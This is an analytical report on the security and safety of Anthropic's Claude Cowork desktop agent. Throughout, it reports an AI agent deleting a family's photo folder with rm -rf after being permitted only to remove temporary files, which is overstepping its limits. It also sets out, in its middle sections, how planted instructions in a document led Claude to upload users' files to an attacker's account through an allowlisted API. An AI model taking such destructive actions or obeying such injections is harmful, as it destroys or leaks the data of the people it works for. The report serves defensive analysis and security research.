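At launch, Anthropic said that Claude could reach only what the user gave it access to and would ask before taking "any significant actions". It also warned that Claude could "take potentially destructive actions (such as deleting local files) if it's instructed to", and that users should give it "very clear guidance" about such actions because it might misinterpret an instruction. Anthropic added that attackers might try to redirect Claude through prompt injections. It said it had built "sophisticated defenses" against these, but that the industry was still working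 out how to make agents safe.

Anthropic's phrase "if it's instructed to" is less reassuring than it looks, because Claude may misread a request or mistake a prompt injection for the user's instruction. Journalists reported the warning differently. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Claude Cowork* said Claude would delete a file only if instructed, while SmarterX's *Anthropic Just Launched Claude Cowork. It's Already Raising Red Flags* said it might do so if the user's instructions were unclear.

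Anthropic did not define "significant", so a user could not tell from the announcement whether Claude would ask before moving 400 files or before replacing one file with another.

Early reviewers saw many permission prompts. Whizy Kim, who tried Cowork for Tech Brew's *Thanks to Claude Cowork, I'm finally at Inbox Zero* (2026), got one at nearly every step and found this understandable but cumbersome. SmarterX reported that Claire Vo, founder of ChatPRD and host of a podcast on using AI, complained of too many prompts for approval to open files. Opening a file is one of the least destructive things Claude can do with it. Frequent prompts for such actions could make users less attentive before a more important prompt appeared, as they had in Claude Code.

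The announcement was also misleading about where injections come from. Anthropic described them as arriving through "content it might encounter on the internet", and press reports repeated this. Nolan wrote of instructions hidden in content on the open web, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Desktop agent that works in your files* referred to content that Claude might encounter online. Someone who only wanted a folder sorted, without any browsing, could reasonably have concluded that the warning did not apply to them.

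But a downloaded file can carry an injection too. Within hours of the launch, a commenter in the Hacker News launch thread gave everyday examples, such as a tax guide or a document that someone posts to a homeowners' association's Facebook page. The commenter added that people aren't suspicious of such files the way they are of programs they download.

One of Anthropic's defences at the time applied specifically to the web. When Claude fetched a page, the software summarised it first. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said this was partly to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Willison mentioned the technique in his launch-day review. A PDF already in the connected folder would not go through that step.

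### The first help page

Anthropic referred users to a help page for details. A copy archived on 10 February 2026, four weeks after the launch, shows Anthropic's advice while Cowork was still a preview. At least some of the advice dates from the first week, because Willison quoted four of the tips on launch day and ITPro reported the suggestions about a single folder and backups a few days later.

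In the February copy, Anthropic advised users to:

- avoid giving Claude access to sensitive files, such as financial documents, passwords and personal records;
- consider creating a dedicated working folder for Claude, and keep backups of important files;
- limit Claude's browser extension and any extra network access to sites they trusted;
- install only verified desktop extensions, which connect Claude to other programs, and check what permissions each one requests;
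- watch for suspicious actions that might indicate a prompt injection, and stop the task if something seemed wrong.

The help page was more accurate than the announcement in two ways. Anthropic warned there that injections could hide in "websites, emails, or documents", although it put the warning under its advice about browsing, where a user with an offline task might not look. It also wrote that Claude could "permanently delete" files, whereas in the announcement it had mentioned only deletion, which many people would take to mean moving files to the Trash.

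Anthropic's February page listed only its training and scanning against prompt injections under "Our safety measures". It suggested only user precautions against Claude misreading a request. The list now also includes a prompt before permanent deletion.

The page ended with a section called "Your responsibility", which began, "You remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf." Anthropic's examples included messages sent, purchases made, and "data accessed or modified". If Claude misread a request and ruined a folder of invoices, the user would seem to be responsible. An injection is a harder case because Claude would be acting for the attacker, and it is debatable whether that counts as acting on the user's behalf. Anthropic did not address this on the page. Its current guide keeps the section's opening sentence and adds scheduled tasks and control of the user's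 screen to the examples.

### "I do not think it is fair"

Willison objected most to the last tip in the list. He wrote that he did "not think it is fair" to tell people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection. He repeated the point in the Hacker News thread, where he said he had briefly hoped that Anthropic had found a design safe against such attacks.

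He called the product "really smart" and thought Anthropic was being honest, because no developer could guarantee that a new attack would never get through its filters. He also credited Anthropic for the sandbox, which was on by default and protected users better than his own habit of running Claude Code with the prompts off. But he worried that people would not take prompt injection seriously until it caused a high-profile incident.

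Rieseberg answered him in the thread, pointing to the VM and writing that there was "much more to do" and that the documentation reflected how early the product was. That is a fair explanation for such demanding advice, but it did not help the people who had to follow it in the meantime.

Another commenter compared the tip to telling people not to click on suspicious links, and expected it to be about as effective. The commenter thought Anthropic should have built the system so that injections did no harm. A third replied sarcastically that operating systems should likewise stop every intruder and police should catch every criminal. The third commenter was right that no defence is perfect, but the critics were objecting to a plan that depended on an office worker noticing what the filters had missed.

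Others were more worried about accidents. One commenter expected "many stories from parents, non-technical colleagues, and students" who had broken their computers beyond repair. Because Cowork runs in a VM, this fear was more reasonable for the files in the connected folder than for the computer itself.

### Those who found the warnings sufficient

VentureBeat praised Anthropic for "a notable display of transparency" and called it unusual to devote so much of a product launch to the product's dangers, but the article left open whether ordinary users were ready to give folder access to an AI that might misunderstand them.

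Some commenters in the Hacker News thread went further. One wrote that nobody could do anything in an Anthropic product without running into permission requests and warnings, and thought Anthropic would probably make clear that Cowork manipulates the user's computer. Another argued on principle that users are adults who can consent to whatever they like, however irrational it may look to others, and that software is worse when it protects people from their own choices. This commenter made an exception for companies that trick people into consenting, but did not think Anthropic was doing so.

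The other commenter argued that consent has to be informed and that many users would not realise what they were agreeing to, but did not dispute the right to take risks. Their position seems stronger to me given the announcement as written, because even a careful reader would not have learned from it which actions Claude asks about or that a document on their own disk could carry an attack.

 

A third defence was that the early users could look after themselves. Only Max subscribers had access at launch, and one commenter thought they were likely to be at least "semi-technical". This defence applied for four days, until Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers on the $20 plan.

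### Which advice an ordinary user can follow

Keeping a backup takes no expertise. In *Claude Coworks*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, recommended it as a simple answer to the fear of deletion. The user copies the folder to a place Claude cannot reach and restores it if the files are lost. A copy inside the connected folder would be as exposed as the original. Even people who know better neglect backups. One Hacker News commenter said that most developers at their own company had no Time Machine backups. A backup also doesn't protect against theft, since the attacker keeps the stolen copy.

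Several commenters asked why Cowork did not keep earlier versions itself, perhaps by running Git in the background. Others replied that Git suits text but would have to store nearly a full copy of each version of most office documents and photos. One commenter suggested a button to restore the files to an earlier state, using the snapshots that modern file systems can take. Any of these approaches would have used disk space, but they would have protected people who never read the help page.

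A dedicated folder is also easy to set up, and it works well for some of the advertised tasks. Someone who wants a report from scattered notes can copy the notes into it. It is poorly suited to tidying, because the files that need sorting are elsewhere. The user could copy the whole Desktop into the folder and let Claude sort the copy, which protects the originals from deletion but still lets Claude read everything in them.

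The advice to withhold financial documents conflicts more directly with what Anthropic advertised. One of the three examples in the announcement was making an expense spreadsheet from screenshots, and receipts are financial documents, if fairly harmless ones. The launch video showed Claude organising a Desktop, and a Hacker News commenter sarcastically pointed out that it contained folders named "Documents", "Photos" and "Projects". Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) quotes the security company PromptArmor making the same criticism, that Anthropic told users to keep sensitive files away from Claude while encouraging them to let it organise their Desktop. To follow both suggestions, a user would first have to go through the Desktop and remove anything sensitive, which is much of the work they wanted Claude to do.

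Kim's experience shows why people would ignore the conflict. Claude sorted Kim's "chaotic" Desktop by file type, left the existing folders alone and gave the screenshots sensible names. One success is weak evidence about rare failures, but most users would have had a similar one and seen no reason to prepare more carefully the next time.

Giving "very clear guidance" is hard because users have to foresee how Claude might misunderstand them. Kim gave Claude very detailed rules for clearing out an inbox of more than 10,000 messages and was happy with the result. But when Kim asked it to label pitches from public relations firms, it also labeled newsletters, and it still missed some pitches after a clarification. Wrong labels are easy to correct, but if Kim had asked Claude to delete the pitches, the same misunderstanding would have removed the newsletters too.

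To follow the advice about trusted sites, users must know in advance which sites a task will require. In a comment on simonw, Willison's newsletter, a would-be founder who does not program called the advice "entirely impractical", because at the start of a project they had no idea which sites Claude might need. They were considering buying a separate computer for Claude. Even a site the user trusts may display text from strangers, such as reviews or comments. Users need even more technical knowledge to judge a desktop extension's permissions, though not to stick to extensions in Anthropic's directory.

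On the February page, Anthropic gave a longer and more realistic version of the tip that Willison criticised. It wrote that users should not expect to check every command, but should notice if Claude opened files or websites they had not mentioned, or if the task grew beyond what they had asked for. An attentive person with no technical training could spot some of these signs.

Users would have to be watching to notice an attack. According to the policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, Cowork hid the commands behind labels such as "using bash", and users had to click to see the details. Vo, however, thought Cowork showed non-technical users too much of its inner workings. The designers could hardly satisfy both, since the details that would help someone notice an attack also confuse most people. Anthropic had also advertised Cowork as a way to queue up several tasks and leave Claude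 to them, "much more like leaving messages for a coworker". A user who worked that way would not be watching when an injection took effect.

By the end of launch week, PromptArmor had published a demonstration in which a planted file made Claude send another of the user's files to an attacker. PromptArmor, too, argued that non-technical users should not have to detect such attacks.

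## Instructions hidden in files: the January 2026 demonstration and the repair

On 14 January 2026, two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor showed how a planted document could make Claude give away a user's files. In its report *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of confidential property records to Cowork, uploads a document and asks Claude to use it to analyse the records. The document contains instructions that the user cannot see. Claude follows them and sends a loan estimate, with financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account. The attacker can then ask Claude questions about the estimate.

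Cowork never asked the user to approve the transfer. Users could see the command by expanding an entry in Cowork's record of its work, but few would look there, and the file would probably have been sent by the time they did. In Claude Code with its default settings, a programmer would have seen the command before it ran. Even that might not have helped much, because many of Anthropic's testers approved plainly dangerous commands.

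This was a demonstration, and neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic reported that anyone had stolen real files this way. PromptArmor ran it on Claude Haiku, which The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* described as Anthropic's weakest model. A second test used Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In that test, a user building an AI tool uploaded a malicious guide to connecting it with other software, and Claude sent customer records to the attacker. PromptArmor did not say how many attempts it made in either test, so the results show that the attack was possible but not how often it would work.

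In both tests the user wanted Claude to follow the document. In the main demonstration, the document posed as a skill, which is a set of instructions for Claude. Claude therefore had to accept some of its instructions and reject others. PromptArmor wrote that an ordinary document would have worked as well. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* later described the attack as needing no interaction beyond opening the file. That slightly overstates the case, since the user also had to connect a folder and give Claude a task, but people do both whenever they use Cowork.

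### The same flaw in October 2025

PromptArmor credited Johann Rehberger, whose phrase "normalization of deviance" Willison had used, with discovering the underlying flaw. He found it in claude.ai before Cowork existed. Security Boulevard attributed the flaw to Claude Code, but Rehberger had tested the feature that lets the chatbot run programs on Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic had recently given that feature access to the internet. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, the access was on by default for certain plans. The default setting was called "Package managers only", a name that suggests Claude could reach only sites that distribute software. Rehberger read the list of permitted addresses and noticed that the first entry was Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other programs use Claude.

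*Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes his attack. A user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained planted instructions. Claude followed them, saving the user's most recent conversation as a file and uploading it to another Anthropic account. The attack therefore did not depend on a skill or any other document that the user wanted Claude to obey. Anthropic's documentation gave a limit of 30 MB per upload, enough for most office documents.

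Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a service that passes such reports to companies. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned the safety of the model. He disagreed, writing: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic told him that flaws of this kind were in scope and that its process had gone wrong.

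He also proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic had not adopted this remedy by January, and Cowork launched with the same flaw.

The Decoder asked whether security had received enough attention in a product that Anthropic built in a week and a half. That speed may have mattered less than the eleven weeks before the work began, when Anthropic already had the report and a workable remedy. Cowork also made the flaw more serious, because a user could expose a whole folder of documents they had never thought of sending anywhere, whereas a chatbot user exposed uploads, past conversations and linked services.

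### Why the virtual machine did not help

The VM kept Claude inside the connected folder, as Anthropic intended. But the confidential records were in that folder, so the network allowlist was the only remaining barrier.

Anthropic's API had to be on that list because Cowork cannot work without it. Anyone with an Anthropic account can use the API, and each request carries a key, a secret code that identifies the account. The planted instructions supplied the attacker's key, a tactic Willison (2026) called "a creative workaround". When Claude sent the file, Cowork's proxy let the request through because the address was permitted. It did not check whose account would receive the file.

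Anthropic wrote afterwards that the sandbox had "worked perfectly", yet the data had left. The company had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations for Claude. It now recommends treating each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that permission to reach an address is permission to use every function available there. The entry for Anthropic's API existed so that Claude could work, but it also allowed a user's files to go into anyone's account. Similarly, if a user permits a file-sharing site so that Claude can download one template, and strangers can open accounts there, Claude can also upload the user's files to a stranger's account.

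Anthropic repaired the flaw with a second proxy, inside the VM, that intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes on only those that carry the session's own token. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to happen in the VM because a request from Cowork looks like any other by the time it reaches Anthropic's servers. Rehberger had proposed essentially the same fix.

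Anthropic has not dated the repair, but in May 2026 it wrote that it had fixed the flaw.

The repair protects only one address. Rehberger had warned that other entries on the default list might allow similar attacks, and users can add their own entries. Connectors bypass the network limits, and PromptArmor considered them a major risk, though its demonstration did not need them. The new proxy runs inside the VM, so an agent that gained full control of the VM could presumably tamper with it.

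Anthropic's second lesson was that the widely used components, such as the software that runs the VM, had held up, and the part that failed was the proxy it had written itself.

### Training, scanning and their measured results

Even with the exit closed, Claude might obey planted instructions, and Anthropic tries to prevent that in several ways. It trains Claude to continue the user's task when it meets an injection. It checks what Claude's tools return with classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as "suspicious" and "harmless". A classifier can be a small, fast AI model, and it can inspect the content before Claude reads it. Anthropic also uses probes, which look for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity. Auto mode adds its own check of Claude's actions.

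Scanning makes Claude slower, but Anthropic prefers it to searching the logs later. After a successful injection, the logs contain only an authorised request that went through, and nothing marks it as theft.

These defences compare the instructions in a document with what the user wants, so they are weak when an attacker gets the user to make the request. Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026 used this approach and succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. Newer models may be no better at resisting such attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which the company released in September, states that this model refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated, in tests without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products.

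Test results for injections in outside content have improved a great deal. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported an earlier success rate of 1% for an attacker who combined several known techniques, and described it as a meaningful risk. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that, in a test from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, in a Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, the stronger of the two models that PromptArmor fooled, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt and 63% of the time with 100 attempts.

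Later figures come from a different test, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the new test with Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes because Claude models were already passing almost all of the old one. The new test uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, 5.5% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, whose system card Anthropic published in July 2026.

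The success rate of injections also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat found in the Opus 4.6 system card that injections never worked in a restricted programming environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model controlled a screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported a success rate of 7.03% in programming, which safeguards reduced to 2.09%. The rise from zero may be due more to a better attack tool than to a weaker model.

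Opus 4.8 did much worse in the browser, with an attack success rate of 31% before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is still compatible with a true success rate of 1% or 2%.

Opus 5.5 matched or improved on Opus 5 in every injection test that Anthropic reported. The smaller models' resistance to injection has also moved closer to that of Opus 5.5, which matters because PromptArmor's main demonstration used a smaller model. Pogorelec (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in programming and computer use. On a separate Gray Swan test, Haiku 5.5 remained weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it controlled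 a screen.

None of these figures measures Claude sorting a folder of office documents in Cowork. The programming tests probably come closest, since Claude runs commands on files in both. Those tests suggest that an attack like PromptArmor's would fail far more often against a late-2026 model than it did in January.

### What 0.1% means over many files

A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but Claude may read hundreds of files in one task. Suppose that every file contains an attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success regardless of what happens with the others. The chance that at least one of *n* files succeeds is then

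1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For 100 files this comes to 9.5%. For the 400 files in the translator's Downloads folder it is 33%, and for 1,000 files 63%.

Hardly anyone has 400 malicious files. If one file in 1,000 carried an attack, a figure invented for this example, the risk per file would fall to one in a million, and the translator's risk for the whole folder to 0.04%. She could reasonably accept that. But if a million people sorted such a folder, about 400 of them would fall victim, so the same rate is a much more serious problem for Anthropic than for any single user.

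The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one reveals nothing about the next. The published results allow a check, because the single-attempt rate can be put into the formula and the prediction compared with what the testers measured:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
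| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | about 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer test | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer test | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower in every case. The gap for Opus 4.7 could be due to rounding, since "about 0.1%" might mean 0.06%, but the gap between 99% and 63% is too large for that.

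This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If a model is vulnerable in only 6 of 100 situations, and an attack works in those 6 once in 60 tries, a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time on average across all 100. After 100 attempts the success rate is 4.9%, about half of what the formula predicts. It can never exceed 6%, because the attacker always fails in the other 94 situations.

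An attacker who learns from failures, however, makes better attempts later. For example, Embrace The Red reports that Rehberger's attack worked the first time he tried it, but Claude then refused it for a long while until he found another version that worked.

An attacker can make the failed attempts in private and send only the version that worked. A user who receives that file may therefore face a risk closer to the success rate for 100 attempts than for one. For Opus 4.7, that would be closer to 5% than 0.1%, if the attack works as well in the user's folder as it did in the attacker's tests.

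Copies of one model tend to respond to the same text in much the same way, so attacks that reuse a file are not independent. If 10,000 people give Claude the same malicious document, the number of victims could be zero or several thousand, rather than the ten expected from a 0.1% attack success rate.

### Could an injection delete or change files?

PromptArmor and Rehberger both demonstrated attacks that stole copies of files and left the originals in place, so a victim who opened the folder afterwards would have found nothing missing.

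Destroying files would in some ways be easier for an attacker than stealing them. An injection can delete or change a file by making Claude use the write access the user has already granted, whereas stealing one requires getting the data past the network limits. The allowlist and its repair therefore don't prevent this kind of damage. Anthropic accepts that a compromised Claude "could still damage what's inside the workspace folder".

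The evidence that hidden instructions could make Claude damage a user's files is indirect. In Rehberger's attack, Claude created a new file on the attacker's instructions, but in a temporary workspace on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's disk. PromptArmor found that a damaged PDF could disrupt Cowork. After Claude had tried to read the PDF once, every later message in that conversation produced an error. PromptArmor thought an attacker could probably use an injection to trigger this error, but did not demonstrate it. Neither Rehberger nor PromptArmor tried to make Claude delete or alter a user's documents, and the attack success rates that Anthropic publishes by type of task do not show how many of the attacks aimed at damage.

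Once Claude mistakes planted text for the user's wishes, deleting a file is technically no harder for it than uploading one. The user's request probably affects how suspicious an instruction to delete files looks. Such an instruction has nothing to do with summarizing a report, but it could pass for part of the job if the user has asked Claude to tidy a folder, which was among the first uses Anthropic suggested.

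In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported, as one of the model's main safety improvements, that it was much less likely than Anthropic's recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. That should help somewhat, but a model that is careful by default can still be misled by a well-made injection.

Limits on the folder itself are more dependable. By May 2026 Anthropic could mount a folder in Cowork's VM as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Commands in the VM can't damage a read-only folder, though an attacker could still try to steal its contents through an injection. The third mode prevents deletion, but Claude can presumably still change the files' contents.

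For many users, a changed file would be worse than a missing one. Someone who notices that an invoice is missing can restore it from a backup. If an injection replaces the bank account number on the invoice, the file keeps its name and location, and the next backup copies the false number.

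## Deleted family photos and the deletion prompt, February 2026

About three weeks after PromptArmor's demonstration, a Cowork user lost thousands of files with no attacker involved. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco Bay Area, wrote on X that he had asked Claude to organise his wife's desktop and that Claude had deleted 15 years of her photographs. Apple helped him recover them. *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm linked to AI, dates the deletion to 7 February 2026, less than four weeks after Cowork's launch.

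### Davidov's account

Claude had started work on the desktop when it asked for permission to delete temporary Office files. Word and Excel create these files while a document is open and normally remove them afterwards, so any that remain are clutter. Davidov agreed. By his account, Claude then tried to rename something and deleted the folder that held all the photos his wife had taken with her camera, including those of the children, friends' weddings and the family's travels.

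Claude itself reported the mistake. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude wrote that its script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". The folder was the existing "photos" directory. In December 2025 a Claude Code user had reported losing a home folder to the same command, which does not ask for confirmation.

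Davidov then searched for the photos, and Bennett (2026) quotes his account in *AI apologizes for deleting family photos*. The photos were not in the Trash, because Claude had deleted them with a command, or in iCloud Drive, which had already synchronised the desktop's new arrangement. His wife did not have Time Machine, and disk recovery programs found nothing. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* lists Time Machine among the methods that failed, which suggests she had a backup, but dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files* agrees with Bennett that she did not.

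Finally he called Apple, whose support staff pointed him to an iCloud feature he had not known about. It lets users restore files for 30 days after they disappear from iCloud Drive. Davidov wrote that he was watching "tens of thousands of files" load.

Reports differ on how many photos were deleted. NDTV says over 15,000, and *Fifteen Years in a Single Command*, from the podcast About Claude AI, repeats that figure. Bennett writes that Davidov recovered almost 27,000 files. Both numbers could be right, since the folder also held the children's illustrations and many cameras can save each picture as two files. But NDTV gives no source for its number, and Bennett's fits better with Davidov's "tens of thousands".

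Nearly everything known about the case comes from Davidov. The AI Incident Database lists it as alleged and cites one news report, from NDTV, which retells his post. The other reports draw on the same post, so they add little corroboration, and none quotes a reply from Anthropic. The only other evidence is the screenshot of Claude explaining its own mistake, which is weaker evidence than a log of the commands because a model can be wrong about what it did.

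Still, the story is believable. Davidov gave his name, and he has no obvious reason to discredit AI agents. According to dev.ua, he had said a few months earlier that his fund had replaced its analysts with such agents. The details, including the empty Trash, also fit how these systems work.

First-hand accounts of other losses in Cowork are scarce. *Claude Cowork Is a Productivity Test Enterprises May Fail* (Barry, 2026) quotes Brian Madden, a technology executive at Citrix who had tested Cowork for several weeks, as saying that "files get destroyed". He did not describe a particular case, so it is unclear whether he meant deletion or bad edits. Nobody has published the number of Cowork tasks that end in a loss, and the rate can hardly be estimated from one well-described accident.

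### Permission for one kind of file

Cowork's folder boundary worked as Anthropic designed it. Davidov had connected the desktop, and Claude apparently touched nothing outside it. But the boundary did not protect the irreplaceable folder of photos on the desktop.

Davidov's consent did not protect the photos either. He had sensibly agreed to let Claude delete temporary Office files, but Claude then deleted a folder of photographs, and nothing in his account suggests that it asked him again. Because he consented in ordinary language and the command acted on a location on the disk, the software would have had to turn "temporary Office files" into a list of file names and refuse to delete anything else for his consent to limit the command.

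Claude's use of a script made the deletion harder to catch. A script runs a series of commands together, so one that renames 50 items and removes a leftover folder may look like a single step to the person watching. The photos were probably gone before Davidov could have seen that something was wrong.

It is unclear why Claude thought the folder was empty. One possible explanation, which the published quotes neither confirm nor rule out, is that Macs and Linux handle capital letters differently. By default, a Mac treats "Photos" and "photos" as the same name, while Linux normally treats them as different names. Claude was running Linux commands on a folder stored on a Mac. If it believed the desktop held both the old "photos" and a new, empty "Photos", it could have removed the old folder while trying to remove the empty one.

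Whatever led Claude to believe the folder was empty, it could easily have tested that belief with `rmdir`, a Linux command that removes a folder only if it is empty. The command would have failed with an error message and left the photos in place. Claude instead chose a command that works whether or not the folder is empty, so the accident resulted from both a wrong belief and a careless choice of command.

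Anthropic's help page advised against giving Cowork access as broad as Davidov did when he connected a desktop with 15 years of photographs on it. But Anthropic was also advertising exactly this use. *Organize files across your desktop*, an Anthropic page of suggested uses, invites people to give Cowork access to a cluttered desktop "and walk away". The page lists Opus 4.5 as the model, which Opus 4.6 succeeded on 5 February, so Anthropic probably wrote it before the accident. Davidov was in the position that Nik Kale, an engineer at Cisco, had described to Barry in January, when he said that users of such agents become accountable for actions "they didn't explicitly perform".

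Other agents have had similar accidents. Landymore mentions a programmer who complained that a Google agent had wiped a hard drive when it was supposed to clear a cache, a store of temporary files. As in the Cowork case, the user had asked the agent to delete something worthless.

### When Anthropic added deletion protection

Anthropic now lists "deletion protection" among Cowork's safety measures. Before Claude permanently deletes any file, the user sees a permission prompt and must select "Allow". Anthropic describes this in both its safety guide and its introduction to Cowork.

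The copy of Anthropic's safety guide archived on 10 February 2026, three days after Davidov's loss, has no such entry. It still describes Cowork as a Mac product, so it seems to show the page before that day's Windows release.

No exact date for the change is public. Anthropic does not mention deletion protection in its release notes from January to November. The earliest mention may be an undated question-and-answer page where Zilliz, a database company, says Cowork is designed to require explicit permission before permanent deletion. A search index dates its copy to 15 February. If that date is right, Anthropic introduced or at least documented the protection within about a week of the accident. Index dates are often unreliable, though, and Zilliz does not give its source.

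The prompt may also be older than its description. Anthropic had promised at launch that Claude would ask before significant actions, and Davidov says Claude did ask him before deleting the Office files. His account doesn't show whether that request was an early version of the deletion prompt, enforced by the software, or only a question Claude chose to ask in the conversation. If it was only a question, nothing technical would have stopped Claude from deleting files without an answer. There is no evidence that his case led Anthropic to add the protection, although the timing might suggest it.

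### What one "Allow" covers

Anthropic does not document whether selecting "Allow" permits Claude to delete one file, everything it has proposed to delete, anything in the folder, or anything for the rest of the session. Nor does it say whether the prompt lists the files. Anthropic says the user must select "Allow" before Claude can perform "deletion tasks". The plural may suggest a broad permission, but it is weak evidence.

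The answer would decide whether the prompt could have saved the photos. Suppose that Davidov's wife had 40 temporary Office files on her desktop, and that he answered the first prompt as he did:

| One "Allow" covers | Prompts before the photos are at risk | Another prompt before the photos go? |
|---|---|---|
| One file | 40 | Yes, one for each photo |
| The files Claude proposed to delete | 1 | Yes, one for the folder |
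| Everything in the connected folder | 1 | No |
| The whole session | 1 | No |

Asking about each file would be the strictest rule, but probably a bad one. After 40 prompts about worthless files, many users would approve the next one without reading it, as Anthropic's study of Claude Code users suggests. Under either of the two broadest rules, users would get one warning that deletion is possible and no protection after that. A permission tied to a fixed list of files looks best. Under that rule, Davidov would have seen two prompts, the second about a folder named "photos".

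A deletion prompt that lists the files would be harder to build than a simple yes-or-no prompt. The software would have to determine what a script will delete before running it, or intercept each deletion and check it against the list. The second approach seems feasible, since Anthropic can already connect a folder in a way that blocks all deletion.

It is also unclear whether a user can turn the protection off. Anthropic writes in its safety guide that Claude asks before permanent deletion "by default", but names no setting that changes this. In Skip, one of Cowork's approval modes, Claude works without pausing to ask. Anthropic lists one exception in its introduction to Cowork, for connector tools that the user has set to "Always ask", and does not mention deletion, so a cautious user should not count on the prompt in that mode. The protection also does not cover computer use, in which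 Claude operates the screen and mouse.

Claude Code's prompts leave less doubt because they show the command. According to Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes*, an update in July 2026 also made Claude Code's auto mode ask the user before it runs the deletion command `rm -rf` with unresolved variables. A variable stands for a value, such as a folder's location, and if the value can't be determined from the command, the user can't tell what will be deleted. The rule would help less in a case like Davidov's if the script named the folder outright, because Claude was sure which folder to delete but wrong about what was in it.

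### Two scans with one name

Files can also disappear without being deleted. Suppose a user connects a folder of 300 scanned papers with names like "scan0041.pdf" and asks Claude to rename each one by the date on the document. Two of the scans, a signed lease ("scan0041.pdf") and a dentist's bill ("scan0057.pdf"), are dated 3 March 2025.

1. Claude renames the lease "2025-03-03.pdf". Nothing is lost, and the folder still holds 300 files.
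2. Claude gives the dentist's bill the same name. If the command is one that replaces existing files without asking, the bill takes over the name and the lease is gone.
3. The folder now holds 299 files, all neatly named. The file called "2025-03-03.pdf" opens normally and shows a dentist's bill.

Claude never issued a command to delete anything. The operating system handled the second step as a single rename, which included removing the file that already had that name. A prompt triggered only by deletion commands would not have appeared.

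Such clashes are more common than people tend to expect. If *n* scans have dates spread at random over *d* days, and each date becomes a file name, the expected number of lost files is

n − d × (1 − (1 − 1/d)ⁿ)

The part after the minus sign is the expected number of different dates, which equals the expected number of surviving files. For 300 scans over five years (1,826 days), it is about 277, so the expected loss is about 23 files. Even for 50 scans from a single year, the expected loss is about three. Losses would probably be higher with real papers, because people often sign or receive several on the same day.

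These figures assume that Claude names files by date alone and does not check for duplicate names. It may well notice duplicates and add "-2" to the second name, or choose an option that refuses to overwrite, as a competent programmer usually would.

Truncation and bad edits can also damage a file without deleting it. Truncating a file means cutting it short, often leaving it empty. A script that rewrites a spreadsheet may empty the file before writing the new contents, and if the script fails in between, the user is left with an empty file under the same name. A bad edit can be harder to spot. For example, if Claude replaces "Mar" with "March" throughout a customer list, it also changes the name "Martin" to "Marchtin".

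In its documentation, Anthropic promises a prompt only for permanent deletion. The documentation doesn't mention overwriting or truncating files, or suggest that a bad edit would trigger the prompt. An early Anthropic tutorial said that Cowork "asks permission before writing", which would cover such edits if it applied to every change, but it more likely meant permission to work in the folder. For the version of its desktop app that companies run on third-party platforms, Anthropic says that the agent can modify files anywhere inside an attached folder.

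A prompt before every edit would make Cowork useless, because people want it to edit files. But a prompt before overwriting a file would appear rarely and would usually be worth reading, since someone who asks for files to be renamed almost never wants one to replace another. The Mac's file manager already asks when a user drags a file into a folder that contains another of the same name. Cowork could also skip the prompt and keep the replaced file under a new name, which would protect people who click "Allow" without thinking.

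### Getting the files back

The usual means of recovery would have worked very differently for Davidov's photos and for the lost lease:

| Means of recovery | The deleted photos | The overwritten lease |
|---|---|---|
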